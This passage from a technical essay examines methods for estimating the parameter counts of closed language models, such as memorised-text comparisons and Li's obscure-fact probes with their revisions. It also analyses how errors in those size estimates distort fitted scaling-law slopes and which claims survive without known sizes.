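Nikolić's method did not use the models' tiers, so the match is some evidence that higher tiers are larger. The bounds are much less useful for estimating how much larger they are. Sonnet and Opus look almost equal in size, but the comparison test could not have put either above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense model available.

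The test also doesn't show which of two closed models is larger. Nikolić compared the closed models with dense open models. Beating a dense model implies having at least as many total parameters, but this reasoning fails when both models may be mixtures of experts. In his results, the trillion-parameter MiMo-V2-Pro scored lower on recall than GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters.

The ratios between models of one family may be more reliable than the sizes themselves. Nikolić's data include three pairs of open mixture-of-experts models from the same family and generation that differ mainly in size:

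| Pair of models | True sizes | Estimated sizes | True ratio | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B and 122B | 397 and 122 billion | 156 and 64 billion | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air | 355 and 106 billion | 234 and 47 billion | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | 400 and 109 billion | 118 and 37 billion | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The individual size estimates are too low by factors of 1.5 to 3.4, but the estimated size ratios are all within a factor of about 1.5 of the true ratios, because the two models in each pair share much of the error. This is encouraging for work on a single family, where the slope depends on ratios, although three pairs are too few to establish an error rate.

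### Obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI estimates a closed model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can get better at reasoning without growing, because a better method may take up no more space than a worse one. But it cannot work out the year a particular small museum opened, so it has to store that fact. Laboratory studies suggest that models store around two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store.

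Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier has questions such as what the capital of Norway is, while the hardest has questions such as which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) or what a little-known computer scientist works on. For questions about researchers, the model must also name a paper, colleague or institution to earn full credit, so it can't succeed by guessing a popular field. A model's score is the average of its scores on the seven tiers.

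To turn scores into sizes, Li uses the log-linear law that he fitted to 93 open models:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

where N is in billions and a score of 1 means 100%. For a closed model, he runs the formula backwards:

N = 10^((score − 0.242)/0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the exponent is 0.584/0.159, or about 3.67, and the estimated size is about 4.7 trillion parameters. Each extra percentage point in the score would raise this estimate by about 16%, and five would roughly double it.

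Li checked the formula by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, 72% were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. He derived the 90% band of about 3.2-fold in either direction from these errors. However, he had already excluded some open models that refused too many questions or had lost knowledge in post-training. Nobody can apply the same filter to closed models with confidence, because it is hard to tell whether a model scored too low for its size without knowing the size. The band is least certain for the largest models. The calibration set includes only two sizes at the top of the range, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, so an estimate of 4.7 trillion is an extrapolation.

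### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion and back to 4.7 trillion

The first version of the paper, released in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely on social media. Two outside researchers then reran Li's code and found two main problems.

The first was in the scoring. In that version, a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer earned, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hardest tiers. According to the paper, negative tier scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised small models' scores the most, because they make more wrong guesses, and so flattened the line through the open models. On a flatter line, the same high score corresponds to a much larger model.

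The second problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or incorrect, according to the researchers. In 86 cases, the question named a computer scientist who shared a name with another researcher, so a model could have learned the facts about the intended person and still be marked wrong.

With the floor and the flagged questions removed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 0.26 trillion to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 4 trillion to 1.1 trillion. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, hardly changed, from 589 billion to 564 billion. Both versions of the method therefore looked reasonable on a well-known open model, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differed by more than a factor of six. The researchers presented the 1.5 trillion figure as evidence that the estimates depend heavily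 on choices of method, not as the model's true size.

Li accepted the criticisms. He recalculated the results for different combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models, and got figures for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion. He agreed that he should have published a range instead of a single number. He then revised the paper, removing 89 questions that his own audit had flagged, and included a fuller table of scoring choices. These are some of its results:

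| Points lost for a wrong answer | GPT-5.5 with a floor at zero | GPT-5.5 without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | 4.1 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| 0.5 | 4.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| 1 | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | 4.4 trillion | 0.97 trillion |

The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses no penalty, so scores cannot fall below zero and the floor makes no difference. This leaves researchers one less choice to adjust. With this scoring, the paper currently estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

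Dropping the penalty makes the method harder to manipulate, but it doesn't show that 4.7 trillion is correct. A penalty of a quarter of a point fits the open models slightly better, and it produces an estimate for GPT-5.5 of either 4.1 trillion or 3 trillion parameters, depending on the floor. The estimate also depends on the data. When Li applied the no-penalty rule to the data from his first version, he got 7.6 trillion.

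The choice of penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models appears larger. Without a penalty, the estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a two-point penalty and a floor, they are 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 trillion for Opus. GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses when it doesn't know an answer, while Claude models often decline, so a penalty raises Claude's estimates relative to GPT-4.1's.

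### What survived

The broad relationship between size and factual recall held in both the revised paper and the replication. In the revised paper, size explains 72% to 94% of the variation in recall among open models across all combinations of penalty and floor. In the replication, the relationship remained strong after corrections, but the 90% band widened from 3-fold to 5.7-fold.

Other researchers have proposed a "Densing Law", under which the capability that developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores on Li's test would rise by about 1.3 percentage points per month among models of the same size. In 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found a rise of only 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result also held up in every check the replication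 made. If newer models did score higher than older ones of the same size, a line fitted to the older models would overestimate the sizes of the newer ones.

Li also found that total parameters predict the factual recall of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do, accounting for 67% of the variation compared with 41%. His estimates are therefore best read as estimates of total size.

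Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which came before Li's paper, provides one outside check on the estimates for closed models. The revised estimates, 2.1 trillion and 2 trillion, are both about a third lower than his figure, well within the band. This supports the method, but the band is so wide that any figure from about 0.65 trillion to 6.3 trillion would have fallen within it for both models.

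### Refusals and reversed tiers

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that answers incorrectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. The overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. By Li's formula, that drop would mean Anthropic had cut the model from about 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. More frequent refusals are a much more plausible explanation.

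Such changes can erase or reverse the estimated size differences between tiers. Claude Opus 4 also scored 51.1%, so the formula gives it the same 49 billion parameters as Sonnet 4. The formula estimates Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the nominally smaller Claude Sonnet 5 at 584 billion.

Li calls the estimates for models that refuse often "lower bounds". That is reasonable as a warning about refusals, but the estimates can also be too high. The clearest example is an open family, DeepSeek V4, whose sizes are known:

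| Model | True size | Estimate without a thinking step | Estimate with a thinking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

Without a thinking step, the method estimates that DeepSeek's smaller model, Flash, is about eight times as large as its bigger one, Pro. With a thinking step, it puts them in the right order but estimates that Pro is less than twice as large as Flash, when it is 5.6 times as large. If DeepSeek had kept the sizes secret, an outsider who tested only the versions without thinking would have put the two models in the wrong order on the family's scaling curve.

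Li's method also cannot estimate the sizes of the models he used to sort the questions. A question belongs to the sixth tier if Gemini 3.1 Pro answers it correctly and a smaller reference model does not. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore scores 94% on that tier, so Li excludes it and its relatives in the Gemini 3 family from his table of size estimates.

### Why these sizes cannot test every scaling law

Li's estimates are circular in the same way as Bowdon's. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether factual recall grows with size in a closed family and takes the sizes from Li's formula. The formula defines log₁₀ N as (score − 0.242)/0.159. If the researcher now plots the same scores against those sizes, every point will lie exactly on the line

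score = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

The slope will be 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size and the fit will be perfect, even if all the models are really the same size. The slope comes from the open models that Li used for calibration, and the closed family adds no information about it.

Using a different test of factual knowledge makes the problem less obvious but doesn't remove it. A model that knows many obscure facts on Li's test will probably do well on another collection of obscure facts. Scores on the second test will then rise with estimated size, whether the knowledge comes from more parameters, better training data or a greater willingness to answer, and the researcher would be measuring how closely the two tests agree. A study of how memorisation grows with size has the same weakness if it uses sizes inferred from memorised texts.

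Studies of refusal and honesty can go wrong in a similar way. Refusing lowers a model's score, which lowers its estimated size. Someone using these estimates could therefore find that larger models refuse less, even if refusal is unrelated to true size.

The comparison is not inherently circular for an ability that has little to do with factual recall, such as planning a long series of actions. But it still shows only that models that recall more facts also plan better. To conclude anything about parameter count, the researcher must assume that differences in recall within the family come mainly from size. The DeepSeek and Claude examples show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

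### Comparing the estimates

The two memory-based methods disagree strongly about absolute sizes. Nikolić offers only lower bounds for closed models, but he also reports the estimates from his curve before halving them. Li's formula gives sizes for the same GPT-4.1 models:

| Model | Estimate from memorised texts | Estimate from obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion |
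| GPT-4.1 mini | 21 billion | 500 billion |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7 billion | 71 billion |

The estimates from obscure facts are 10 to 24 times as large as those from Nikolić's curve. His curve underestimates the size of most mixture-of-experts models, but it was never off by more than about fivefold in his tests on open models, so this explains only part of the gap. The methods agree more closely on relative sizes. The full model is about 17 times as large as nano by one method and about 30 times by the other. They would therefore give fairly similar slopes across the whole family, although they place mini quite differently between the other two.

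The next table compares the query-based results with some of the figures from prices, speeds and reports. The second column gives minimums, so a much higher estimate in the same row does not contradict them. Li's paper gives scores but no sizes for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so their sizes in the table are calculated from those scores with his formula. *MEDEC* lists its figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo under the name ChatGPT.

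| Model | Lower bound from memorised texts | Estimate and 90% band from obscure facts | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 billion | 245 billion; 77–780 billion | *CodeFusion*: 20 billion, later withdrawn; *MEDEC*: 175 billion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 390 billion; 120 billion–1.2 trillion | Erdil: 200 billion; *MEDEC*: 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | None | Erdil: 400 billion; *MEDEC*: 175 billion |
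| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion; 0.5–5.1 trillion | Premoli and colleagues: 46 trillion; 14–150 trillion |

For GPT-4o, the size estimates are within a factor of two of each other. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they differ by a factor of twelve, and the withdrawn figure of 20 billion is well below the range estimated from obscure facts. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the sources may not all describe the same model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate based on prices is 29 times the one based on obscure facts, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

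## What does an error in the sizes do to a fitted curve?

How much size errors change a family's fitted slope depends mainly on how they differ between tiers. If every tier's size is off by the same factor, the slope can stay the same, even when that factor is as large as the gap between the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. But a threefold error in a single tier can change the slope by more than a quarter.

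On a logarithmic scale, multiplying a size by some factor means adding a constant. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's true size, w the logarithm of its estimated size and u the error:

w = x + u

A threefold overestimate gives u = 0.48, and a threefold underestimate gives u = −0.48. The true law is score = a + bx, but a researcher who knows only w has to fit the scores to w. Least squares, the standard method, then gives

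fitted slope = Cov(w, score) / Var(w)

The covariance (Cov) measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the variance (Var) measures how widely one quantity varies.

An imaginary family has true sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters and scores of 50, 60 and 70. With sizes in billions, x is 1, 2 and 3, so the scores lie exactly on the line score = 40 + 10x, and the true slope is 10.

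### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose every estimate is too large by the same factor, so that u is the same number c for all tiers. All the points move to the right by the same distance. Substituting x = w − c into the law gives

score = (a − bc) + bw

The slope is still b, and only the intercept changes. If all three sizes in the example are three times too large, the intercept falls from 40 to 35.2. This shift does no harm within the family, but it matters when someone applies the line to a model whose size comes from elsewhere. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the true law predicts a score of 80, while the shifted line predicts 75.2.

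An estimation method can also exaggerate or understate the ratios between sizes. In that case

w = m + s(x − m)

where m is the log size at which the estimate is correct and s is the amount of stretching. Solving for x and substituting it into the law gives a slope of b/s. If s is 2, a tenfold difference looks like a hundredfold one and the slope falls from 10 to 5. If s is ½, the slope doubles to 20. Price-based estimates are exposed to this error because nobody knows whether size grows in proportion to price or with its square.

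With two models, any error in the sizes is a common factor plus a stretch. Open-weight pairs, whose true sizes are known, show how large the stretch can be. Nikolić's estimates from memorised texts would have made the slope about 32% too steep for the two Qwen3.5 models, 12% too steep for the Llama 4 pair and 25% too flat for the GLM-4.5 pair. Li's estimates from obscure facts would have made it nearly three times too steep for the DeepSeek V4 pair with a thinking step.

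A third kind of error adds the same number of parameters to every model, for example because one count includes a component that another leaves out. Adding c to a size N matters a great deal for a small model and very little for a large one. A small step in true log size becomes a step only N/(N + c) as long on the estimated scale, so the slope at that point becomes

b(N + c)/N

Adding the same number of parameters to every size shifts smaller models further on a log scale, so a straight line becomes a curve. In the example, adding 10 billion parameters to each tier changes the sizes from 10, 100 and 1,000 billion to 20, 110 and 1,010 billion. The gain per tenfold increase in size, originally 10 points throughout, becomes 13.5 points between the two smaller tiers and 10.4 between the two larger ones, which looks like diminishing returns. Subtracting 5 billion from each tier instead gives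 gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points, which looks like accelerating returns.

An error of this sort contributed to a well-known disagreement about how large a model to train with a given amount of training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best size grows with compute to the power 0.73, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50 in 2022, which means a model 3.2 times as large. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the gap to Kaplan's team studying small models and leaving out the embedding weights, which convert tokens into numbers, when it counted parameters.

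Pearce and Song tested the effect of leaving out embeddings by training five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. When they counted all the weights, the exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.49. When they left the embeddings out of both the sizes and the compute, the same models gave 0.74. Leaving them out makes small models look disproportionately small, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. The formula Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla models implies that embeddings double the parameter count of a model with 10 million other parameters, but add only 5% at 1 billion and 0.2% at 100 billion. The problem therefore mostly disappears for large models, although the lookup tables in the smallest Gemma 4 models show that it can still distort the lower end of a family.

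### One wrong tier

For closed families, the most likely mistake is a worse size estimate for one tier than for the others. Suppose a researcher correctly estimates the two smaller models at 10 and 100 billion parameters but estimates the largest at 3,000 billion when it actually has 1,000 billion.

The values of w are now 1, 2 and 3.48, with a mean of 2.16. Their distances from the mean are −1.16, −0.16 and 1.32, and the scores' distances from their own mean are −10, 0 and 10. The products of the paired distances add up to 24.8. The squares of the distances in w add up to 3.11, so the fitted slope is 24.8/3.11, or about 8.0.

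If the researcher instead divides the largest size by three, the same calculation gives about 12.7. For a future model with 10 trillion parameters, where the correct score is 80, the first line predicts about 75 and the second about 87.

For small errors, there is a simple approximation. An error u in the log size of one model changes the slope by about

−b × u × (x − x̄) / S

where x̄ is the mean log size and S is the sum of the squared distances from that mean. The tiers at the ends of the range therefore have the most influence. The middle tier in the example has almost none, because it lies exactly at the mean. Tripling its size or dividing it by three lowers the slope only to 9.3.

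The shape of the curve, however, depends heavily on the middle tier's estimated size. Although the true line is straight, an estimate three times too large makes the gain per tenfold increase in size appear to rise from 6.8 points in the lower half of the range to 19.1 in the upper half, suggesting accelerating returns. An estimate three times too small reverses the two figures, suggesting sharply diminishing returns.

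| Assumed sizes (billions) | Error | Fitted slope | Gain per tenfold increase, lower half | Gain per tenfold increase, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 100, 1,000 | None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30, 300, 3,000 | All tripled | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | Ratios squared | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20, 110, 1,010 | 10 billion added to each | 11.7 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| 10, 100, 3,000 | Largest tripled | 8.0 | 10 | 6.8 |
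| 10, 100, 333 | Largest divided by three | 12.7 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 10, 300, 1,000 | Middle tripled | 9.3 | 6.8 | 19.1 |
| 10, 33, 1,000 | Middle divided by three | 9.3 | 19.1 | 6.8 |

Errors at both ends can add up. If the smallest size is three times too small and the largest three times too large, the slope falls to 6.8. If both errors are reversed, it rises to 19.1.

### Random errors flatten the line

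If each estimate has its own random error, unrelated to the model's true size or its score, the fitted line will be too flat on average, even with many models.

Let V be the variance of the true log sizes and v the variance of the errors. The errors are unrelated to the scores, so they add nothing to the covariance:

Cov(w, score) = Cov(x + u, a + bx) = bV

They do make the estimated sizes more spread out than the true ones:

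Var(w) = V + v

Dividing the first by the second gives

fitted slope = b × V/(V + v)

Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. It happens because the largest size estimates tend to be too high. The models' scores are then too low for the sizes on the axis, which pulls down the right-hand end of the line. The smallest estimates tend to be too low, which pulls up the left-hand end.

More data does not remove the bias. In *Berkson Error*, Arslan (2026) simulated 3,000 data points with a true slope of 0.8 and random errors about 70% as large as the typical variation in the true values. Over 1,000 repetitions, the fitted slope averaged 0.54, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope, because the large sample narrowed the intervals without correcting the bias.

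Random errors also weaken the correlation between size and score, as *Measurement error in time-series analysis* points out. A poor fit to estimated sizes is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Keogh and White (2014) note in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* that random error also makes a curved relationship look straighter, so it could hide a real plateau in a scaling curve.

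### Why the range of sizes matters

The formula depends on how large the errors are compared with the spread of the true sizes. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that measurement errors generally matter less when the true values are more spread out. This is a problem for model families, whose tiers may cover a much narrower range of sizes than a large collection of open-weight models.

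*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives roughly a threefold 90% band for its estimates, which means that 90% of them should be within a factor of three of the true size. If the errors in log10 size are normally distributed, the band extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side. A factor of three is 0.48 in log10 units, so the standard deviation is 0.48/1.645, or about 0.29, and the variance v is about 0.084.

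Three tiers spaced evenly on a log scale across a tenfold range have log sizes of, say, 1, 1.5 and 2, so V is about 0.167. The formula then gives 0.167/(0.167 + 0.084), or 0.66, so the fitted slope shrinks by about a third. For many models spread evenly on a log scale across a 10,000-fold range, V is about 1.33 and the slope shrinks by only 6%. The next table repeats the calculation for narrower and wider bands.

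| True sizes | Loss of slope with a twofold band | With a threefold band | With a tenfold band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers over one tenfold range | 17% | 33% | 69% |
| Three tiers over two tenfold ranges | 5% | 11% | 36% |
| Many models over four tenfold ranges | 2% | 6% | 22% |

These figures, including the 33%, apply to a large sample of models at those three sizes, each with its own error. A single family has only three errors, so its slope depends heavily on chance.

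For three tiers, the distribution of fitted slopes can be calculated directly. The calculation again assumes that the tiers span a tenfold range, the band is threefold, the errors follow a normal distribution and the scores lie exactly on a line with a slope of 10. The fitted slope is then too flat about two times in three. The median is about 8.3, while the average is about 9.5 because a few very steep slopes pull it up. 90% of the slopes fall between 5 and 18. In the family with 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, which covers twice the range on a log scale, the 90% interval narrows to roughly 7 to 14.

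A researcher with three tiers should therefore not divide the fitted slope by 0.66 to undo the flattening. That correction would make the average slope about 14 instead of 10, and it would not reduce the wide scatter.

The published band for a single model can also make the problem look worse than it is within a family. Any error that the tiers share multiplies all their sizes by the same factor, which doesn't change the slope. If the errors of different tiers have a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the error variance differs between tiers, and the large-sample loss in slope for the narrow family falls from 33% to 9%. Nikolić's pairs of open models suggest that tiers do share some of their error, but they don't show how much.

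### When error does not flatten the slope

Random error in the sizes flattens the fitted slope when the estimates scatter around the true sizes, but not when the true sizes scatter around the estimates. The second case is called Berkson error, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in *Are There Two Regressions?* (1950).

The difference is easiest to see with group averages. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of several inhabited islands contaminated by a nuclear accident. If researchers measure the radiation at enough places on each island, they can assign the island's average dose to everyone who lives there. People's true doses vary around this average, but the differences are unrelated to the assigned dose.

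Berkson error therefore has the form

x = w + u

with u unrelated to w, whereas in the earlier case it was unrelated to x. The covariance is now

Cov(w, score) = Cov(w, a + bw + bu) = b × Var(w)

Dividing by Var(w) gives b, the true slope. In Arslan's simulation of this case, the average fitted slope was 0.80, and 96% of the confidence intervals contained the true value. The errors still scatter the scores around the line, which makes the fitted slope less certain.

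Something similar would happen if a researcher assigned 10 billion parameters to every small tier on the market, and 10 billion was their true average on a logarithmic scale. A statistical prediction can also have Berkson error, provided it equals the average true log size of models with the same evidence. Such predictions lie closer to the overall mean than the true values do, because weak evidence justifies only a small departure from that mean.

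In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li estimates a model's size by running his fitted line backwards from its score, so a model that scores e points above a line with slope k gets an estimated log size that is too high by e/k. This error is unrelated to true size in the calibration data, so it flattens slopes later fitted to the estimated sizes. A regression that predicted log size directly from score would instead give Berkson error, which is unrelated to the estimated size, among models like those used for calibration. Because size explains 91% of the variation in scores, such a regression would move each of Li's estimated log sizes 9% of the way towards the calibration average. If that average corresponded to 30 billion parameters, the estimate for GPT-5.5 would drop from 4.7 trillion to about 3 trillion.

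Even this would do little for a single family. The calibration models run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, so a 9% adjustment offsets the flattening across that range, but a family covering only a tenfold range needs a much larger one. With a threefold band, the large-sample slope would rise only from 6.6 to 7.3 when the true slope is 10.

The protection is also weaker when a regression includes a second variable, such as the amount of training data. Arslan simulated two related causes with true effects of 0.6 and 0.4. When he predicted each cause from its own evidence alone, the fitted effects averaged 0.67 and 0.53. They were correct only when he predicted each cause from both pieces of evidence. With ordinary random error, the fitted effects averaged 0.43 and 0.33. If size is badly estimated, some of its effect can therefore be attributed to another variable that tends to rise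 with it.

### Correcting the slope

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study diet, because people's food diaries are inaccurate. Keogh and White describe a correction called regression calibration, which replaces each measurement with the expected true value given that measurement. To work out the expected values, researchers need either the true values for part of the sample or repeated measurements with independent errors.

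Neither is easy to get for closed models. Developers do not release true sizes for part of a family, and two published estimates of the same model's size may not have independent errors, as with Erdil's and *MEDEC*'s matching figures for GPT-4o. Treating such estimates as independent would make them look more reliable than they are, so the correction would be too small.

Repeated estimates also cannot reveal a common factor or a stretch, because every repetition may contain the same mistake. Keogh and White recommend trying out a range of assumed values for such errors. In large samples, a stretch of s combined with random errors gives a slope of

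b × sV/(s²V + v)

If an estimation method halved the log distances between tiers of 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, that error alone would double the fitted slope from 10 to 20. Random errors with a threefold band would lower it to about 13. Correcting only for the random errors would move the slope back toward 20, further from the true value of 10.

All of these formulas assume that, for a given true size, the error in the estimated size is unrelated to the score. Sherlock and colleagues call an error that breaks this assumption a differential error. The circular estimates based on benchmark scores are an example, because the error and the score rise together.

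Size estimates can also be less certain for some models than for others. Li's are least certain for the largest models, and in a three-tier family the largest model is one of the two that most influence the slope. Keogh and White warn that uneven or differential errors can bias a slope in either direction.

### Perturbing the Chinchilla sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these effects on real scaling data. After finding that the ambiguity in Chinchilla's published parameter counts hardly affected its results, they asked how wrong the counts could have been before the results changed. They deliberately distorted the sizes of the 50 models in four ways and refitted the Chinchilla law each time:

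L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They also recalculated the number of training tokens per parameter that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Chinchilla's best-known result is that this number stays at about 20 as compute grows. They repeated each fit on 4,000 random resamples of the data to measure uncertainty.

| Error | Distorted size | Range tested | Effect on the exponent α | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
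|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor | cN | c from 0.001 to 1,000 | Almost none | Different level, still flat |
| Constant added | N + c | c up to about 40 million in either direction | Rises from 0.20 to 0.48 as c increases | Rises or falls with compute |
| Stretch | μ(N/μ)^s, where μ is the geometric mean size | s from 0.32 to 3.2 | Divided by s | Rises or falls with compute |
| Random noise | N × e^δ, where δ is random with standard deviation σ | σ from 0.01 upwards | Falls slowly and becomes very uncertain | Higher and less certain, roughly flat |

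If every parameter count is wrong by the same factor c, the fitted coefficient A becomes A × c^α and the exponent α barely changes. In a log-linear law, the same error changes only the intercept. If every count were three times too high, the optimal number of tokens per parameter would fall from 20 to about 7, but it would still be the same at every compute budget. The fits failed only at the two smallest factors, 0.001 and 0.004.

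Adding or subtracting a constant had a much larger effect. The smallest Chinchilla model has only 42 million parameters, so subtracting 40 million leaves just 2 million. Across the range of constants, the share of avoidable loss removed by a tenfold increase in size went from 37% to 67%. The floor E rose from 1.57 to 1.90 and A grew exponentially, while B and β showed no clear trend. After a constant shift, no single exponent fits all the sizes, so the result depends on which sizes are in the data.

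The stretch results matched theory almost perfectly. The fitted exponent was about 0.35/s, so it ranged from 1.1 at the strongest compression to 0.11 at the strongest exaggeration. E, B and β again showed no clear trend, and A fell as s increased. The stretch also changed Chinchilla's advice about data. The best number of tokens per parameter grows with training compute to the power

(α − β)/(α + β)

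This power is close to zero in the original results because α and β are nearly equal. If s is ½, the fitted α doubles and the power becomes about ⅓, so ten times the compute would seem to require 2.2 times as many tokens per parameter. If s is 2, the same increase in compute would seem to require fewer than half as many.

Random noise mostly made the fit less certain. The exponent α fell roughly with the logarithm of σ, A also fell, and E fell slightly. At σ = 3.16, where a typical error is about 24-fold, the data barely constrained A or α. A threefold 90% band corresponds to a σ of only 0.67.

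Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that Chinchilla's main results withstand sizable errors. That is fair for the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, but not for every part of the law. In the stretch test alone, the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls with size varies tenfold.

### Fifty known models and three unknown ones

The Chinchilla results also have protections that a closed family lacks, including more data. The fitting code comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication that fits five constants to 240 data points, whereas a three-tier family has only three points to fit two constants.

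With so many models, one wrong size has little effect on the slope. In a log-linear fit to models of the 50 Chinchilla sizes, tripling the largest size would lower the slope by about 3%. In the family of 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, the same error lowers it by 20%. Independent errors with a threefold band would lower the slope of the 50-model line by about 15%, and chance would typically move it by about another 6% in either direction. For three tiers spanning a tenfold range, the 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 times the true slope.

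The real uncertainty in Chinchilla's sizes was also small, at most 15.2%. Overestimating the largest of the three imaginary tiers by 15.2% would lower the slope only from 10 to 9.7. Three tiers are far more workable when researchers know their sizes this accurately.

A large set of models can help reveal what kind of error its sizes contain. Adding a constant to 50 sizes bends the curve most at the small end, and one badly wrong size stands out from its neighbours. With only three models, a bend could come from a wrong size for any one of them, a constant added to all three sizes, or a real change in the rate of improvement, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

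## What can be claimed without knowing the sizes?

The claim that larger models score higher depends only on the order of the tiers, so poor size estimates don't affect it as long as that order is right. Claims about the shape of the curve also require some limit on the possible sizes, because without one, rising scores will fit almost any rising curve.

### Testing the order of the tiers

The usual tool is a rank correlation such as Spearman's ρ. A researcher ranks the models by size, ranks them again by score, and correlates the two sets of ranks. ρ is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. The ranks stay the same if every size is tripled or every ratio between sizes is squared. An error in a single tier doesn't change them either, unless it is large enough to make two models swap places. In the imaginary family of 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, tripling the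 largest size cuts the fitted slope by a fifth but leaves ρ at 1.

Ranks still depend on which parameters the researcher counts. When the five Gemma 4 models are ordered by total parameters, their MMLU Pro scores rise at every step, so the rank correlation ρ is 1. When they are ordered by active or effective parameters, the mixture-of-experts model outscores models ranked above it, and ρ falls to 0.7.

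Three tiers rise in order by chance one time in six, so a single three-tier family can't reach the conventional 5% threshold. A four-tier family can, at one in 24, but combining families is usually more practical. If the families are independent, their chances multiply, to one in 36 for two three-tier families and one in 216 for three. These figures assume that the researcher predicted a rise. If the researcher would have been equally ready to report a fall in all three families, the last figure doubles to one in 108.

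Counting pairs of models helps when a family is slightly out of order. Three tiers make three pairs, and if two neighbouring tiers have swapped places, the other two pairs are still in the right order.

### The BeQu benchmark

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted 20 models to list every fact they could about each of 500 random Wikipedia subjects. Their benchmark, BeQu, checks the answers against a collection of Wikipedia and web text. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the collection supports, and recall is the share of the collection's facts that the model's statements cover. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, with a maximum of 1.

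| Family | Small tier | Middle tier | Large tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 0.213 | Sonnet 4.6: 0.348 | Opus 4.6: 0.374 |
| GPT | GPT-5 nano: 0.162 | GPT-5 mini: 0.311 | GPT-5.4: 0.402 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.093 | 12B: 0.203 | 27B: 0.224 |
| Gemini | 3.1 Flash-Lite: about 0.34 | 3 Flash: 0.452 | 3.1 Pro: 0.390 |

The researchers report that scores rise with size in the Claude, GPT and Gemma families, which would happen by chance one time in 216. They leave out Gemini, where the order breaks because Flash scores higher than Pro. Including Gemini weakens the result only a little. Of the 12 pairs of models within the four families, 11 are in the expected order, and a result at least that good would happen by chance one time in 144.

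Mixed generations are a bigger problem. In both the Claude and the GPT rows, the smallest model is from an older generation than the largest, so newer training could explain part of the rise. In a separate experiment with 200 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski tested successive GPT models, and the full GPT-5 scored only 0.165. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but replacing GPT-5.4's score with this one would put the full model far below mini and about level with nano. The probability of doing as well by chance in the four families would then rise to one in 32, or to one in 10 if GPT-5 really scores below nano.

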